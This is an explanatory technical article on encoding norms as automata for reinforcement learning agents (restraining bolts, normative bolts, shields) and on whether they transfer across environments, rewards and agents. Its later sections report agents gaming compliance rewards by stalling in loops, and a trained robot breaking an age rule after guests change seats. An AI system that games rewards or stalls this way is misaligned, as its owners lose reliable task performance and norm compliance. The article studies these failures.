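# Restraining bolts, normative supervisors and shields: does a norm written as an automaton still work when the environment, the reward or the agent changes?

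## Norms, automata and what it means to carry a rule to a new setting

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The reward describes a task but usually leaves out the legal, social and ethical rules that people expect anyone doing the task to follow. For example, an agent that earns points for eating ghosts in Pac-Man will eat them even if its owner doesn't want it to. Since about 2018, researchers have tried to add such rules by writing them in a formal logic, turning them into a small automaton or a base of logical rules, and attaching the result to an agent that someone else built for another purpose.

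Four devices of this kind recur in the literature. A restraining bolt gives a learning agent extra reward when its behaviour satisfies a formula, while a normative restraining bolt takes reward away when the behaviour breaks a norm. A normative supervisor uses a theorem prover to check the agent's possible actions against a set of norms. A shield blocks or replaces actions that would break a specification, and its designers compute it from a model of the environment. In each case the rule is, in principle, separate from the agent, which suggests it might be reused on another map, for another task or with another agent. Whether it still works there depends on details of the decision problem and the logic.

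### The agent's decision problem

The standard description of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. Pr(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the number the agent receives for taking a in s. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. R is the task reward, which covers the agent's job apart from any norm.

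One example is the Travelling Merchant, a small grid world that *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) uses as its test bed. A merchant leaves home, gathers wood from trees and ore from rocks, and sells both at a market on the far side of the map. Bandits attack on some squares, and the merchant can fight, hand over its goods or try to run. The merchant earns points for gathering and for unloading at the market, and loses points for unloading anywhere else.

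A policy π picks an action for every state. To compare policies, one adds up the reward that each can expect from a starting state s, with later rewards counting for less:

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ], where s₀ = s and π chooses each action.

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much value a reward loses with each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a sale that brings 100 points ten steps away is worth 100 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 points, now. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) uses γ = 0.999 in its experiments, which would make the same sale worth 99 points. An optimal policy has the highest attainable value from every state.

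In most of this work the agent knows neither Pr nor R at the start and has to explore. The most common learning method, Q-learning, keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward that follows from taking a in s. Each time the agent moves from s to s′ and receives reward r, the method shifts Q(s, a) a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. After learning, the agent takes the action with the largest entry for its current state. Each entry therefore combines the effects of the environment, the reward and the agent's available actions in one number, and nobody can recover the three separately from it.

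To the agent, a state may be a pair of coordinates or a screenful of pixels, with no explicit mention of markets or sunsets. A labelled MDP adds a list of propositions, each true or false at a given moment, and a labelling function L that returns the ones that hold. For example, *home* holds on the starting square, and *sundown* holds once the sun has set. Some definitions label states alone, while others label a state together with the action the agent takes in it. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan use the second kind in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, so a norm can forbid an act, such as extracting wood, as well as a place.

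Labels on states make breaches detectable. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives the example of a rule that any fence must be white, with a second rule that a red fence is not a white one. A state labelled *fence* and *red fence* is then a violation. The agent need not perceive colour. In the set-up of De Giacomo and colleagues, the bolt has its own sensors for facts hidden from the agent.

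### Kinds of norm

A norm is a rule about what an agent ought to do, must not do or may do, and the agent can break it. A "no entry" sign is a norm because an agent can ignore it and enter, which a locked gate would prevent.

An obligation requires something. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) gives the example of the duty to lock the door at night, which logicians write as O(lock | night), meaning that locking is obligatory when it is night. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, as when a shop bans dogs. Permissions in this literature serve only as exceptions, a narrower role than in ordinary speech, as when the same shop admits guide dogs. Nobody can violate a permission, so a customer who leaves the guide dog at home has broken no rule.

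A contrary-to-duty obligation applies only when someone has violated another obligation. For example, guests should arrive on time, but a guest who arrives late should apologise. The standard example in philosophy is that people should not murder, but if they do, they should murder gently. Logicians find such pairs awkward because a formalism that simply rules out lateness cannot specify what a late guest should do.

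Obligations also differ in when they apply. A punctual obligation applies at each moment, as when a cyclist must wear a helmet whenever riding. A maintenance obligation starts with a trigger and holds continuously until a deadline, like the duty to keep a seat belt fastened from when the sign lights up until it goes off. An achievement obligation need only be met once, by a deadline, like the duty to return a library book by its due date. (Neufeld's dissertation classifies the helmet rule as "maintenance"; the later papers call it punctual.) The usual reference for deadlines is *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007), whose typology also covers whether a duty persists after its deadline, as the duty to return a library book does.

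All the norms an agent is subject to, with any priorities among them, make up its norm base.

### Writing a norm as a formula

Linear temporal logic over finite traces, LTLf for short, is the language in which most of these researchers write their norms. A trace is the list of label sets that a run produces, one set per step. Besides "not", "and" and "or" the language has two basic operators, for which De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, give exact conditions:

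- "Next", written ◦φ, holds at a step if there is a following step and φ holds there.
- "Until", written φ U ψ, holds at a step if ψ holds then or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that one.

"Eventually φ", written ◇φ, is shorthand for "true U φ", and "always φ", written □φ, is shorthand for ¬◇¬φ. A run in which the merchant never enters a bandit square satisfies □¬danger, and a run in which the merchant reaches the market at any point satisfies ◇market.

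The restriction to finite runs changes what some formulas mean. On an endless run, "always eventually φ" means that φ keeps recurring. On a finite run, it means only that φ holds at the last step, because "eventually φ" must also be true there and no later step can satisfy it.

LTLf has no operator for "ought", and Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, and Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, disagree about how serious an obstacle that is. The practical way round it is to describe the breach. A violation specification is a formula that becomes true when an agent breaks the norm:

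| Norm | Violation specification | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual: α whenever β | ◇(β ∧ ¬α) | At some step β holds and α does not |
| Maintenance: from β onwards, α until δ | ◇(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) | After β, α fails while the deadline δ is still to come |
| Achievement: after β, α before δ | ◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) | After β, the deadline δ arrives with no α before it |

### One norm compiled by hand

Take the norm "after leaving home, reach the market before sunset". It is an achievement obligation with *home* as trigger, *market* as the thing to achieve and *sundown* as deadline, so its violation specification is

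◇(home ∧ (¬market U sundown)).

Every LTLf formula has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. This is a machine with finitely many states, one of them the start, and a table that fixes the next state from the current one and the labels of the present step. Some states are accepting, and the automaton finishes in one of them exactly when the trace satisfies the formula. Since this formula describes a breach, acceptance is bad news. Three states are enough. In *Idle* the merchant has no errand outstanding, in *Pending*, it has been at home and not yet at the market, and *Violated* is the accepting state. If home and market are different squares, the table looks like this:

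| Current state | Labels at this step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Idle (start) | *home*, no *sundown* | Pending |
| Idle | *home* and *sundown* | Violated |
| Idle | anything else | Idle |
| Pending | *sundown* | Violated |
| Pending | *market*, no *sundown* | Idle |
| Pending | anything else | Pending |
| Violated | anything | Violated |

We can run the automaton on two short days. On one, the merchant stops at a tree and goes straight to market. On the other, it detours for ore.

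| Step | Direct route: labels | State afterwards | Detour: labels | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *home* | Pending | *home* | Pending |
| 2 | *tree* | Pending | *tree* | Pending |
| 3 | *market* | Idle | *rock* | Pending |
| 4 | none | Idle | *sundown* | Violated |
| 5 | *sundown* | Idle | *market*, *sundown* | Violated |

Working through the table by hand shows two consequences that are not obvious from the English sentence. A merchant who enters the market at the same step that *sundown* first appears is too late, because "until" counts only market visits before that step. A run that ends in daylight with the merchant still on the road contains no violation, because a violation requires sundown. Whoever wrote the norm may or may not have intended this.

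The table refers only to three labels, not to coordinates, prices or a learning method. The case for reusing norms depends on this.

### The extended MDP

Attaching the automaton to the agent takes one more construction. Picture the merchant on a stretch of road at noon. Its position does not reveal whether it has already been to the market, yet the penalty at sunset depends on exactly that. The reward now depends on history and the problem is no longer Markov. The remedy is to add the automaton's current state to the agent's own state. With N automata, a state of the extended MDP is a tuple (q₁, …, q_N, s). When the agent acts, s changes with the same probabilities Pr as before, and each qᵢ moves as its own table dictates. The reward becomes

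R′ = R(s, a) + the sum of rᵢ over all automata that reach an accepting state at this step,

where rᵢ is positive for a restraining bolt and negative for a normative one. De Giacomo and colleagues build on an earlier proof that an optimal policy for this larger problem is also optimal for the original, history-dependent one. An ordinary learning algorithm can therefore do the work without any change to its insides. It merely receives some additional inputs and a different reward.

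Adding norm automata to an MDP enlarges its state space. Suppose the merchant's world has 100 states and its norm base holds two deadline norms, each with a three-state automaton like the one above. The extended MDP then has at most 100 × 3 × 3 = 900 states, many of which a run may never reach. Normative restraining bolts, for instance, send an automaton back to its start as soon as it would enter *Violated*, so that it can register a repeat offence. The agent then never occupies that state, and at most 400 combinations remain. The upper bound still grows exponentially with the number of norms, and ten such automata would raise it to about 5.9 million. The automata themselves can also be large, since the translation from formula to DFA is, in the worst case, doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Neufeld and colleagues have seldom found this to be a problem, because most norms use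 few temporal operators and hardly nest them.

The agent learns a policy over tuples (q₁, …, q_N, s). The automaton takes only labels as input, but the policy it helped to train also depends on the agent's own states. If the merchant gets a new map, every line of the automaton's table still applies, while the Q-table has no entries for the new squares.

### What can change, and two ways of carrying a norm

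A norm at work in an agent therefore has several parts. The automaton is a table over labels, and the labelling function ties those labels to one particular environment. The norm also needs a means of enforcement, which may be a penalty of a specific size, a filter that removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses, or a shield. Usually there is also a trained policy, a table or neural network that encodes the norm together with everything else the agent learned.

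Researchers already treat some of these parts as separate. In De Giacomo and colleagues' software, the core code for the agent and the bolt stays the same across domains, while the sensors and formulas are specific to each domain. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) assume that the labelling function is given, because another technique, such as object detection in images, could supply it. This separation is sensible, but experiments that assume the labelling function do not test the part that a change of setting is most likely to disrupt.

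The environment, the task reward or the agent can change while the norm stays the same. The environment may have a new map, different odds of an attack or an earlier sunset. The task reward may change too. If the price of ore doubles, the merchant has more reason to take the detour past the rocks than when someone set the penalty for arriving after dark. The agent may have another learning algorithm, a neural network instead of a table, or a different set of movements. Changing the norms themselves is a separate problem. Neufeld and colleagues address it by learning one Q-function per norm, which they can switch off and on again without repeating the most intensive part of the computation.

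A norm can be carried to a new setting with or without retraining. With retraining, the agent learns a new policy under the old automaton, and compliance depends on the new training. Without retraining, the agent starts work in the new setting with no further learning, and the means of enforcement makes a large difference. If the norm was enforced through penalties during training, only the learned policy is left to produce compliance, and it may respond badly to situations that never came up in training. A filter, however, acts at every step. Neufeld distinguishes between teaching an agent to comply and filtering the actions of an agent that has finished training. Such a filter can be added to a trained agent as soon as it enters a new world, provided that someone has supplied labels for that world.

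Reusing a norm's specification in a new setting does not guarantee that the agent will comply with it. Two experimenters can truthfully report using the same norm even if one agent obeyed it and the other broke it in every episode. Only a count of violations in the new setting can show whether the agent complied. The automaton supplies this count, since each arrival in an accepting state is a violation. But the same labels drive both the enforcement and the count, so if a faulty sensor never reports *sundown*, the count will show no violations even when the merchant breaks the norm.

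A low violation count also means little without the task score. When Neufeld and colleagues gave the merchant only the ban on dangerous squares, it broke no norm but sold nothing. The way to the market led through a dangerous square, so the merchant circled near its home until time ran out.

*NormGym* (2026) evaluates whether agents pick up norms through social interaction, and reports both task success and norm compliance. Its norms are not automata and the agents have to infer them, so the comparison with restraining bolts is loose. Two versions of a deep Q-learning agent were each trained with and without penalties of 20 points per norm violation and 5 per collision. Without the penalties, they completed the task on a familiar layout in 100% and 98.3% of episodes, but completed it while following the norm in only 6.7% and 8.7%. With the penalties, task success fell to 10.7% and 16.0%,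 while joint success rose only to 8.0% and 12.7%. The experiment removed both penalties together, so it cannot isolate the effect of the norm penalty. Because the agents did not reliably comply even on a layout they had already seen, poor compliance on a new one would not be evidence that the norm had failed to transfer.

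## Restraining bolts: extra reward from an outside automaton, tried on different agents

In the Star Wars films, a droid's owner can fit it with a restraining bolt to limit what it does. De Giacomo and colleagues borrowed the name for a problem in reinforcement learning. One party builds an agent for its own purposes. Another party, with authority over the agent's behaviour, wants to restrain it without access to its inner workings, and describes the world in terms that the builder never used. In the video game Breakout, for instance, the agent controlling the paddle may receive as input only the positions of the paddle and ball and the ball's direction. A rule about the order in which bricks must be removed refers to objects that are not among those inputs.

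*Reinforcement Learning for LTLf/LDLf Goals* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018), an early version of the same work, explains why it is preferable not to add the bricks to the agent's inputs. Better sensors cost more (a laser rangefinder instead of a cheap depth camera, for example), and extra inputs enlarge the state space that the agent has to explore. Keeping the two descriptions separate also lets one agent learn under several bolts and one bolt serve several agents.

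### What the bolt sends to the agent

Formally, a restraining bolt is a pair ⟨L, {(φ₁, r₁), …, (φ_m, r_m)}⟩. L is the set of all combinations of labels that the bolt's sensors can report. Each φᵢ is a formula in LTLf or in LDLf, which extends LTLf with regular expressions, and rᵢ is the reward for satisfying it. In Breakout, the rule is that the agent must clear the columns of bricks from left to right. This rule in LDLf is a sequence in which no column is gone for some number of steps, then only the leftmost is gone, then the leftmost two, and so on until all are gone.

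Before training, software turns each formula into its smallest equivalent automaton. Each step of learning then runs as follows:

1. The agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state.
2. The agent's sensors extract its own new state s′, and the bolt's sensors extract the labels ℓ′ that now hold.
3. The bolt advances every automaton from qᵢ to qᵢ′ = δᵢ(qᵢ, ℓ′), where δᵢ is that automaton's transition table.
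4. The bolt sends the agent the new automaton states and any rewards now due. The labels stay inside the bolt.
5. The agent updates its estimates and picks its next action on the basis of (q₁′, …, q_m′, s′).

The agent learns from the reward of the extended MDP, R″, which is the task reward plus rᵢ for every automaton that has just entered an accepting state. In the software, the agent receives two integers, one encoding its own state and one encoding the combined state of all the automata. The bolt contains no model of the world or of the agent. Its designer needs to know only the order of magnitude of the task rewards, to give the rᵢ a suitable scale. De Giacomo and colleagues leave aside how to choose that scale.

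An agent that is rewarded only when the whole wall is down has little to learn from early in training. The 2018 version therefore describes a way to reward partial progress. It assigns every automaton state q a potential Φ(q), which is higher the fewer transitions separate q from an accepting state, and adds γΦ(q′) − Φ(q) to the agent's reward at each step, where q′ is the next automaton state. Suppose a wall has three columns and the potentials are 0, 10, 20 and 30. With γ = 0.999, clearing the leftmost column adds 0.999 × 10 − 0 = 9.99, and each later step without progress subtracts 10 − 9.99 = 0.01. An earlier theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell shows that rewards of this form leave the optimal policy unchanged.

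In the experiments, an episode ends as soon as an automaton reaches an accepting state, so the agent collects the reward rᵢ once. If the episode continues, a formula for a conditional norm can reward the agent at every step merely for not having broken the norm. This problem led Neufeld and colleagues to use penalties instead.

### Theorem 6 and a missing assumption

The central result of the 2019 paper, Theorem 6, concerns a learner that never receives the labels. According to the theorem, learning under a restraining bolt reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning over the extended MDP

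⟨Q₁ × … × Q_m × S, A, Tr″, R″⟩,

whose optimal policies correspond to optimal policies for the original problem. The designer of the bolt would then never have to describe how bricks relate to paddle positions. The world itself connects the two descriptions, and the agent discovers by trial and error as much of the connection as it needs.

The proof starts from a larger problem, in which a state (q, s, ℓ) also includes the current labels ℓ. (Here q stands for all the automaton states together.) The value of a policy in this larger problem satisfies Bellman's equation, which equates the value of a state with the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

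v(q, s, ℓ) = Σ P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) [R″(q, s, a, q′, s′) + γ v(q′, s′, ℓ′)],

with the sum over all q′, s′ and ℓ′. The reward in the brackets does not contain ℓ. De Giacomo and colleagues then point out that q′ follows from q and ℓ′, so that nobody needs ℓ to work it out, and they conclude that

P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) = P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, a).

Once ℓ drops out of the probabilities, the value no longer depends on it. Summing over ℓ′ gives the Bellman equation for the smaller problem, which completes the proof.

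The remark about q′ is correct, but the equation does not follow from it. The probability on the left is a product:

P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) = P(q′ | q, ℓ′) × P(s′, ℓ′ | s, ℓ, a).

The remark removes ℓ from P(q′ | q, ℓ′) and leaves it in the other factor. The paper defines the dynamics as a map from S × L × A to probability distributions over S × L, so the next agent state and the next labels can depend on the current labels. Dropping ℓ requires assuming that, given q, s and a, the current labels add no information about what comes next. De Giacomo and colleagues do not state this assumption. They do describe their assumption about the dynamics as loose, because a designer can always add more labels to L until it holds. But for the proof to work, each hidden fact added to L must also add no information about what comes next once q, s and a are given.

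Their other remarks suggest that they did not believe the equation always holds. In the 2018 version, they concede that leaving the labels out of the policy may discard policies with a better reward. If the equation always held, using the labels could never lead to a better policy. In slides for an October 2018 talk, De Giacomo and colleagues answer "None!" to the question of what relation must hold between the agent's features and the bolt's. Yet on the same slide they say that the resulting policy differs from the one an agent with access to all the features would learn. These statements are consistent if the theorem is read as meaning only that the agent does as well as its own inputs allow. Even this weaker reading requires the smaller problem to be Markov, since otherwise the standard guarantees for Q-learning and related algorithms don't apply.

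### The cocktail party

De Giacomo and colleagues illustrate this assumption with a service robot. The robot can locate the drinks, the snacks and the people, and it earns task reward for each delivery. It cannot tell people apart or keep track of what each has received, so without a bolt it learns to bring one item to anybody by the shortest route. The bolt adds the specification that every person must be served exactly one drink and one snack, and that minors must not be served alcohol. Its sensors report each guest's identity, age and received items, which the researchers suggest a commercial face-recognition service could supply. The simulated party had two guests, two kinds of drink and two kinds of snack, and required four deliveries. After about a minute of simulation, the robot had settled on a policy that satisfied the bolt's specification.

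In the simulation, a robot that cannot perceive age respected an age limit because the guests sat at tables in predefined, known positions, so position determined age. The robot can learn to take wine to the right-hand chair and juice to the left-hand one without any notion of a minor. The missing assumption also holds here, because the age labels add nothing to the robot's knowledge of the chairs and the automaton states already record who has received what.

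De Giacomo and colleagues did not test what happens if the two guests swap chairs after training, but the result can be inferred from their definitions. If the robot has learned to deliver the wine first, its own state and the automaton states are the same as in training until it hands over the glass. The policy therefore selects the same actions, and the minor gets the wine. The bolt's sensors detect the breach only after it has happened. The formula, the automaton and the labels are all still correct in the new arrangement, but the policy fails because it relies on where the guests sat during training.

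Retraining with the guests in random seats would help in some versions of the party:

- If there is enough juice for both guests, the robot can learn never to serve wine. Fixed seats give it no reason to learn this cautious policy.
- At a party with snacks, it can always begin by taking a snack to the left-hand chair. The automaton has to distinguish "the minor has a snack" from "the adult has a snack", so its next state reveals who sits there, and the wine can then go to the right person. The automaton state leaks some of the information that the bolt otherwise keeps from the agent.
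- With one glass of wine, one glass of juice and no snacks, neither method is available. A robot that starts with the juice never serves alcohol to a minor, but at half of the parties it gives the juice to the adult and has only wine left for the minor.

In the last version, a robot that perceived age could complete every party, but one that receives only (q, s) completes at most half. The value of carrying the juice to the left-hand chair depends on who is sitting there, which contradicts the equation in the proof.

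Agents learn regularities of this kind in practice. In *Bad Habits* (2023), which doesn't use restraining bolts, patches of ice push trained agents off their preferred paths, and the agents can then no longer choose the correct goal.

Other work on automata and rewards makes the assumption explicit. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states that labels depend only on the state visible to the agent, and that this state and the history of labels are enough for the Markov property. Reward machines, a related family of automata that output rewards, use labels that are a function of the environment's previous state, the action and the next state. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) explains that in an ordinary MDP, the environment's state and the machine's state are then enough for an optimal policy. Neufeld and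 colleagues, in their 2024 revision of the bolt, also define the labels as a function of the agent's state.

These definitions close the gap but narrow the original idea somewhat. If the labels are a function of the agent's state, a guest's age must be part of that state or follow from it. The designer still doesn't have to write down the connection, but can no longer rely on the theorem when attaching a bolt to an arbitrary agent.

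### The same rule on different agents

The 2019 experiments vary the agent in two games, Breakout and Sapientino. Every agent learned with n-step Sarsa, which is related to Q-learning but bases its updates on the actions the agent actually takes. The exploration rate was 0.2, which conventionally means the agent acts randomly on about one step in five. The table lists the runs for which De Giacomo and colleagues show learning curves.

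| Game | Agent | Specification in the bolt | Training time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, 4 × 6 bricks | Moves sideways and fires | Clear the columns from left to right | 5 minutes | Columns cleared in order |
| Breakout, 4 × 5 bricks | Moves sideways only | Clear the columns from left to right | 1 hour | Columns cleared in order |
| Sapientino | Moves up, down, left, right | Visit two cells of each colour, colours in order | 3 minutes | 14 |
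| Sapientino | Drives forward and backward, turns | Visit all three cells of each colour, colours in order | 1 hour | 21 |
| Cocktail party | Service robot | One drink and one snack each, no alcohol for minors | 3 minutes | 4 |

Breakout offers the better test, because both agents trained under the same rule. One could stand under a column and shoot the bricks away, while the other had to steer a bouncing ball into them. Both learned to clear the wall from left to right, with different policies. The difference between five minutes and an hour suggests that the agent's abilities affect how much retraining a rule needs, but it is only a rough indication. The walls differed in size, and the experimenters chose the time limits in advance, long enough for a compliant policy always to appear, so the times do not measure how soon each agent first complied.

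Breakout also violates the assumption that Theorem 6 needs, although De Giacomo and colleagues do not discuss this. The agent's inputs leave out the bricks, and the automaton tracks only which columns are complete. Whether the ball rebounds or flies on depends on whether a brick is still there, so the agent's next state depends on a label that neither (q, s) nor the action reveals. The firing agent faces a similar problem. Only the last shot at a column changes the automaton's state, but the agent's inputs can be identical before each shot. Both agents still learned the rule. For the firing agent, this is because shooting at the unfinished column is right however many bricks remain in it. The assumption is therefore sufficient for the theorem but not necessary for success. Hidden labels do harm when they change which action is best, as the guests' ages do.

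Sapientino is an educational game in which children program a small robot to visit cells on a 5 × 7 board and beep on arrival. Seven colours occupy three cells each, which explains the scores of 14 and 21. The robot's inputs are its position and heading. The bolt's sensors report the colour of the current cell and whether the robot has just beeped. De Giacomo and colleagues show results for two of the four combinations of robot and specification, and those two differ in both. They say other configurations gave similar results, but we cannot use the published curves alone to separate the effect of a new way of moving from that of a longer task. Because the robot cannot perceive colour, it has to learn where the colours are, as in the party example, and it would fail if the board were rearranged.

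In a further experiment, De Giacomo and colleagues kept the Sapientino agent but replaced the bolt. They moved the agent to a grid world based on the game Minecraft, with ten tasks that involve collecting resources and using tools. The 2019 paper mentions this experiment but omits the results, which are in the 2018 version. The robot that moves in four directions learned the ten tasks in a run of 5 minutes, and the robot that drives and turns learned them in 15. The agent was the same only in the format of its own state and its learning algorithm, while the set of actions, the labels and the automata were new.

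In all these cases the agent learned its policy with the bolt attached. The experiments suggest that a rule can be reused with another agent if that agent is retrained and both agents can perform the task. None of them tested a trained policy under changed conditions without further learning.

### An automaton learned from one agent and given to another

In the 2019 work, a person writes the formula. De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, consider an expert that can perform a task but cannot describe it, and a learner whose inputs and actions differ from the expert's. Imitation usually requires the two to share a representation, because the learner has to interpret the expert's states and actions. A bolt avoids this requirement. Its sensors record only labels while the expert performs the task, software builds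 an automaton from the recordings, and the automaton then supplies rewards to the learner.

Positive recordings, or traces, show the task done properly, and negative ones show it done wrongly. The target is an automaton that accepts all the positive traces and none of the negative ones. To find it, De Giacomo and colleagues use L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* relies on a teacher who answers two types of query. For a membership query, the teacher says whether a given trace belongs to the target behaviour. For an equivalence query, the teacher either confirms a complete proposed automaton or refutes it with a counterexample. With a teacher who knows the target, L* finds it in time polynomial in the size of the smallest correct automaton and the length of the longest counterexample.

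No such teacher exists here, because the expert has already finished acting and never had the automaton in explicit form. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore simulate a teacher from the recorded traces. When asked about a trace, the simulated teacher answers "no" if the trace is among the negative ones and "yes" otherwise. When asked about an automaton, it answers "yes" if the automaton classifies all the recorded traces correctly, and otherwise returns a trace that the automaton misclassifies. The learned automaton approximates the intended behaviour. L* tries small automata before large ones, and De Giacomo and colleagues expect small ones to generalise better because they tend to accept more traces.

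The default answer of "yes" makes the choice of negative traces important. WhiteMech's *Transfer Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, the project's page on the experiments, lists some for the task of visiting red, green and blue in that order, which has only one positive trace. The negative ones include the empty trace, a visit to blue alone, and red followed by green twice. If nobody had recorded a repeated visit to green as a mistake, the simulated teacher would have approved it, and the finished bolt might have rewarded it. This is a nuisance for a task but would be a serious weakness for a norm, because the breaches that matter most may be ones that no expert has ever committed while the sensors were recording.

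In each of three games, the expert played an easier variant than the learner:

| Game | Expert | Learner | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Fires bullets, with no ball in play; its only input is the paddle's position | Bounces a ball and cannot fire; its inputs include the ball's position and speed | Clear the columns from left to right |
| Sapientino | Moves up, down, left, right | Drives forward and backward, turns | Visit red, green and blue in order, with no wrong beep |
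| Minecraft | Jumps directly to any resource or tool | Drives and turns on the grid | Get iron, get wood, use the factory, with nothing else in between |

To check the method, De Giacomo and colleagues wrote down the intended formula beforehand. They used it to sort the expert's traces into good and bad, and again at the end to judge whether the learner had done the task. The automaton that L* produced was usually not identical to the formula's automaton, but in all three games it was consistent with the task, and the learner succeeded. De Giacomo and colleagues give no scores or training times for the learners, but say the results resemble those of 2019. On a conference poster, they describe the expert's traces as "complete enough" for a good bolt. Since they had the intended formula when they sorted the traces, the experiments do not show how well the method would work with a real expert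 whose judgements were patchy or inconsistent.

The transfer works between such different agents because the automaton reads labels, such as "the second column is gone", rather than actions. That label holds whether a bullet or a ball removed the last brick, whereas a rule against firing would mean nothing for a paddle that has no gun. Some labels do describe what the agent has just done, however. In Sapientino the bolt's sensors detect whether the robot has just beeped, and in Minecraft whether it has just picked something up or used a tool. These labels make sense for both expert and learner because both can perform the acts. De Giacomo and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of actions must be related in some way, though the relationship can be loose and nobody has to write it down. In Neufeld and colleagues' later version, the automaton reads actions too, which makes a norm against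 an act easier to write but more heavily dependent on what the next agent can do.

The test environments were also easy. WhiteMech describes both variants of Breakout as deterministic and mentions no chance events in the other two games, so the same actions always lead to the same labels. In every case, the expert passed the learner a goal. Clearing columns in order is the task itself, so an agent that gets the order wrong has failed the task. The 2020 games offer no extra task reward for ignoring the bolt and don't specify what the learner should do after a breach. *Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026) describes the original bolt as a technique for safe reinforcement learning that had to change before it could handle conflicting norms or duties that arise from a violation.

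### No guarantee of compliance

De Giacomo and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a bolt may misbehave. During training, the agent learns what earns the bolt's reward by trying actions, including forbidden ones, and nothing in the bolt prevents a forbidden action. They therefore assume that the agent trains in a simulator, with virtual copies of the bolt's sensors, and then uses the finished policy in the real world. This plan already involves a change of environment without retraining. They also explicitly assume that the simulator reproduces every development in the world that is relevant to learning the task under the rule.

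Restraining bolts do not guarantee compliance after training either. The 2018 version claimed that an optimal policy is guaranteed to satisfy the formulas. The 2019 paper withdraws this with the remark "You can't teach pigs to fly", since whoever writes a bolt may require something the agent cannot do. According to the October 2018 slides, if the learned policy does not satisfy the specification, then no policy could. That is too strong, because at the party with one glass of wine and one of juice, a policy with access to the guests' ages would succeed where the robot's policy fails. The claim also assumes that the bolt's reward outweighs whatever the agent can gain by breaking the rule, because an optimal policy maximises only the sum of the bolt's reward and the agent's own.

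To prove that a trained policy complies, one has to build a model of how the agent's actions affect the bolt's labels, which the bolt was meant to make unnecessary. De Giacomo and colleagues note that with such a model one can apply model checking, which automatically examines all possible runs of a system. *Preemptive Restraining Bolts*, which De Giacomo also worked on, describes a later design that doesn't use extra reward. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues observe there that unconstrained exploration can end in catastrophe both during and after training, so their bolt restricts the agent to a permitted subset of its actions before it chooses.

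## Normative restraining bolts: punishing violations instead of rewarding compliance

Most norms are conditional, and their conditions are usually false. A car must stop if pedestrians are waiting at a crossing, but most stretches of road have no crossing. The formula "if pedestrians are waiting, the car stops" is still true on an empty road, because in logic an if-then statement is true whenever its condition is false. Neufeld and colleagues use this example to explain a fault in restraining bolts. A bolt that rewards a car whenever the formula holds also rewards it for every minute on an empty road, so the car may get more reward by staying on the road than by reaching its destination.

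The obligation to do α whenever β holds has the compliance formula □(β → α), which is true of exactly the runs that never break the norm. Its automaton starts in an accepting state and stays in one as long as β is false, so the bolt rewards the agent at every step. In experiments by Neufeld and colleagues, agents got stuck in cycles to keep collecting this reward. In 2026 they noted that the same procrastination could occur with a method published by Xiao, Li and Wang in 2024, which imposes a single temporal formula on a deep learning agent and also rewards compliance.

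### A merchant who gains by waiting

Tuning the reward does not always help. To show this, Neufeld and colleagues use a small map with one dangerous square, one rock and one tree. The merchant earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for each resource it unloads at the market. A bolt forbids taking wood from trees, and pays r at each step at which □(tree → ¬extract) holds. The merchant stands on the dangerous square, under attack, and can follow one of three policies:

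- Obey (π₁). It fights its way out, extracts the ore and sells it. V₁ = 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹).
- Disobey (π₂). It takes the wood too, and forgoes r at that step. V₂ = 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴.
- Stall (π₃). It stays and keeps trying to escape, which never works, until its damage reaches the maximum after 15 attempts and it loses 50 points. V₃ = r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵.

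Obeying beats disobeying if V₁ − V₂ = rγ⁴ − 50γ⁴ − 100γ¹⁰ is positive. Dividing by γ⁴ gives r > 50 + 100γ⁶, which is 103.14 when γ = 0.9. Obeying beats stalling if

50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵ > r(γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + γ¹² + γ¹³ + γ¹⁴),

where the right-hand side is the bolt's reward for the five extra steps. With γ = 0.9 this becomes 85.66 > 1.428r, or r < 59.99. No number is both above 103.14 and below 59.99. Another discount factor might leave room for a suitable r, but Neufeld and colleagues point out that the agent's owner may already have tuned γ for the task.

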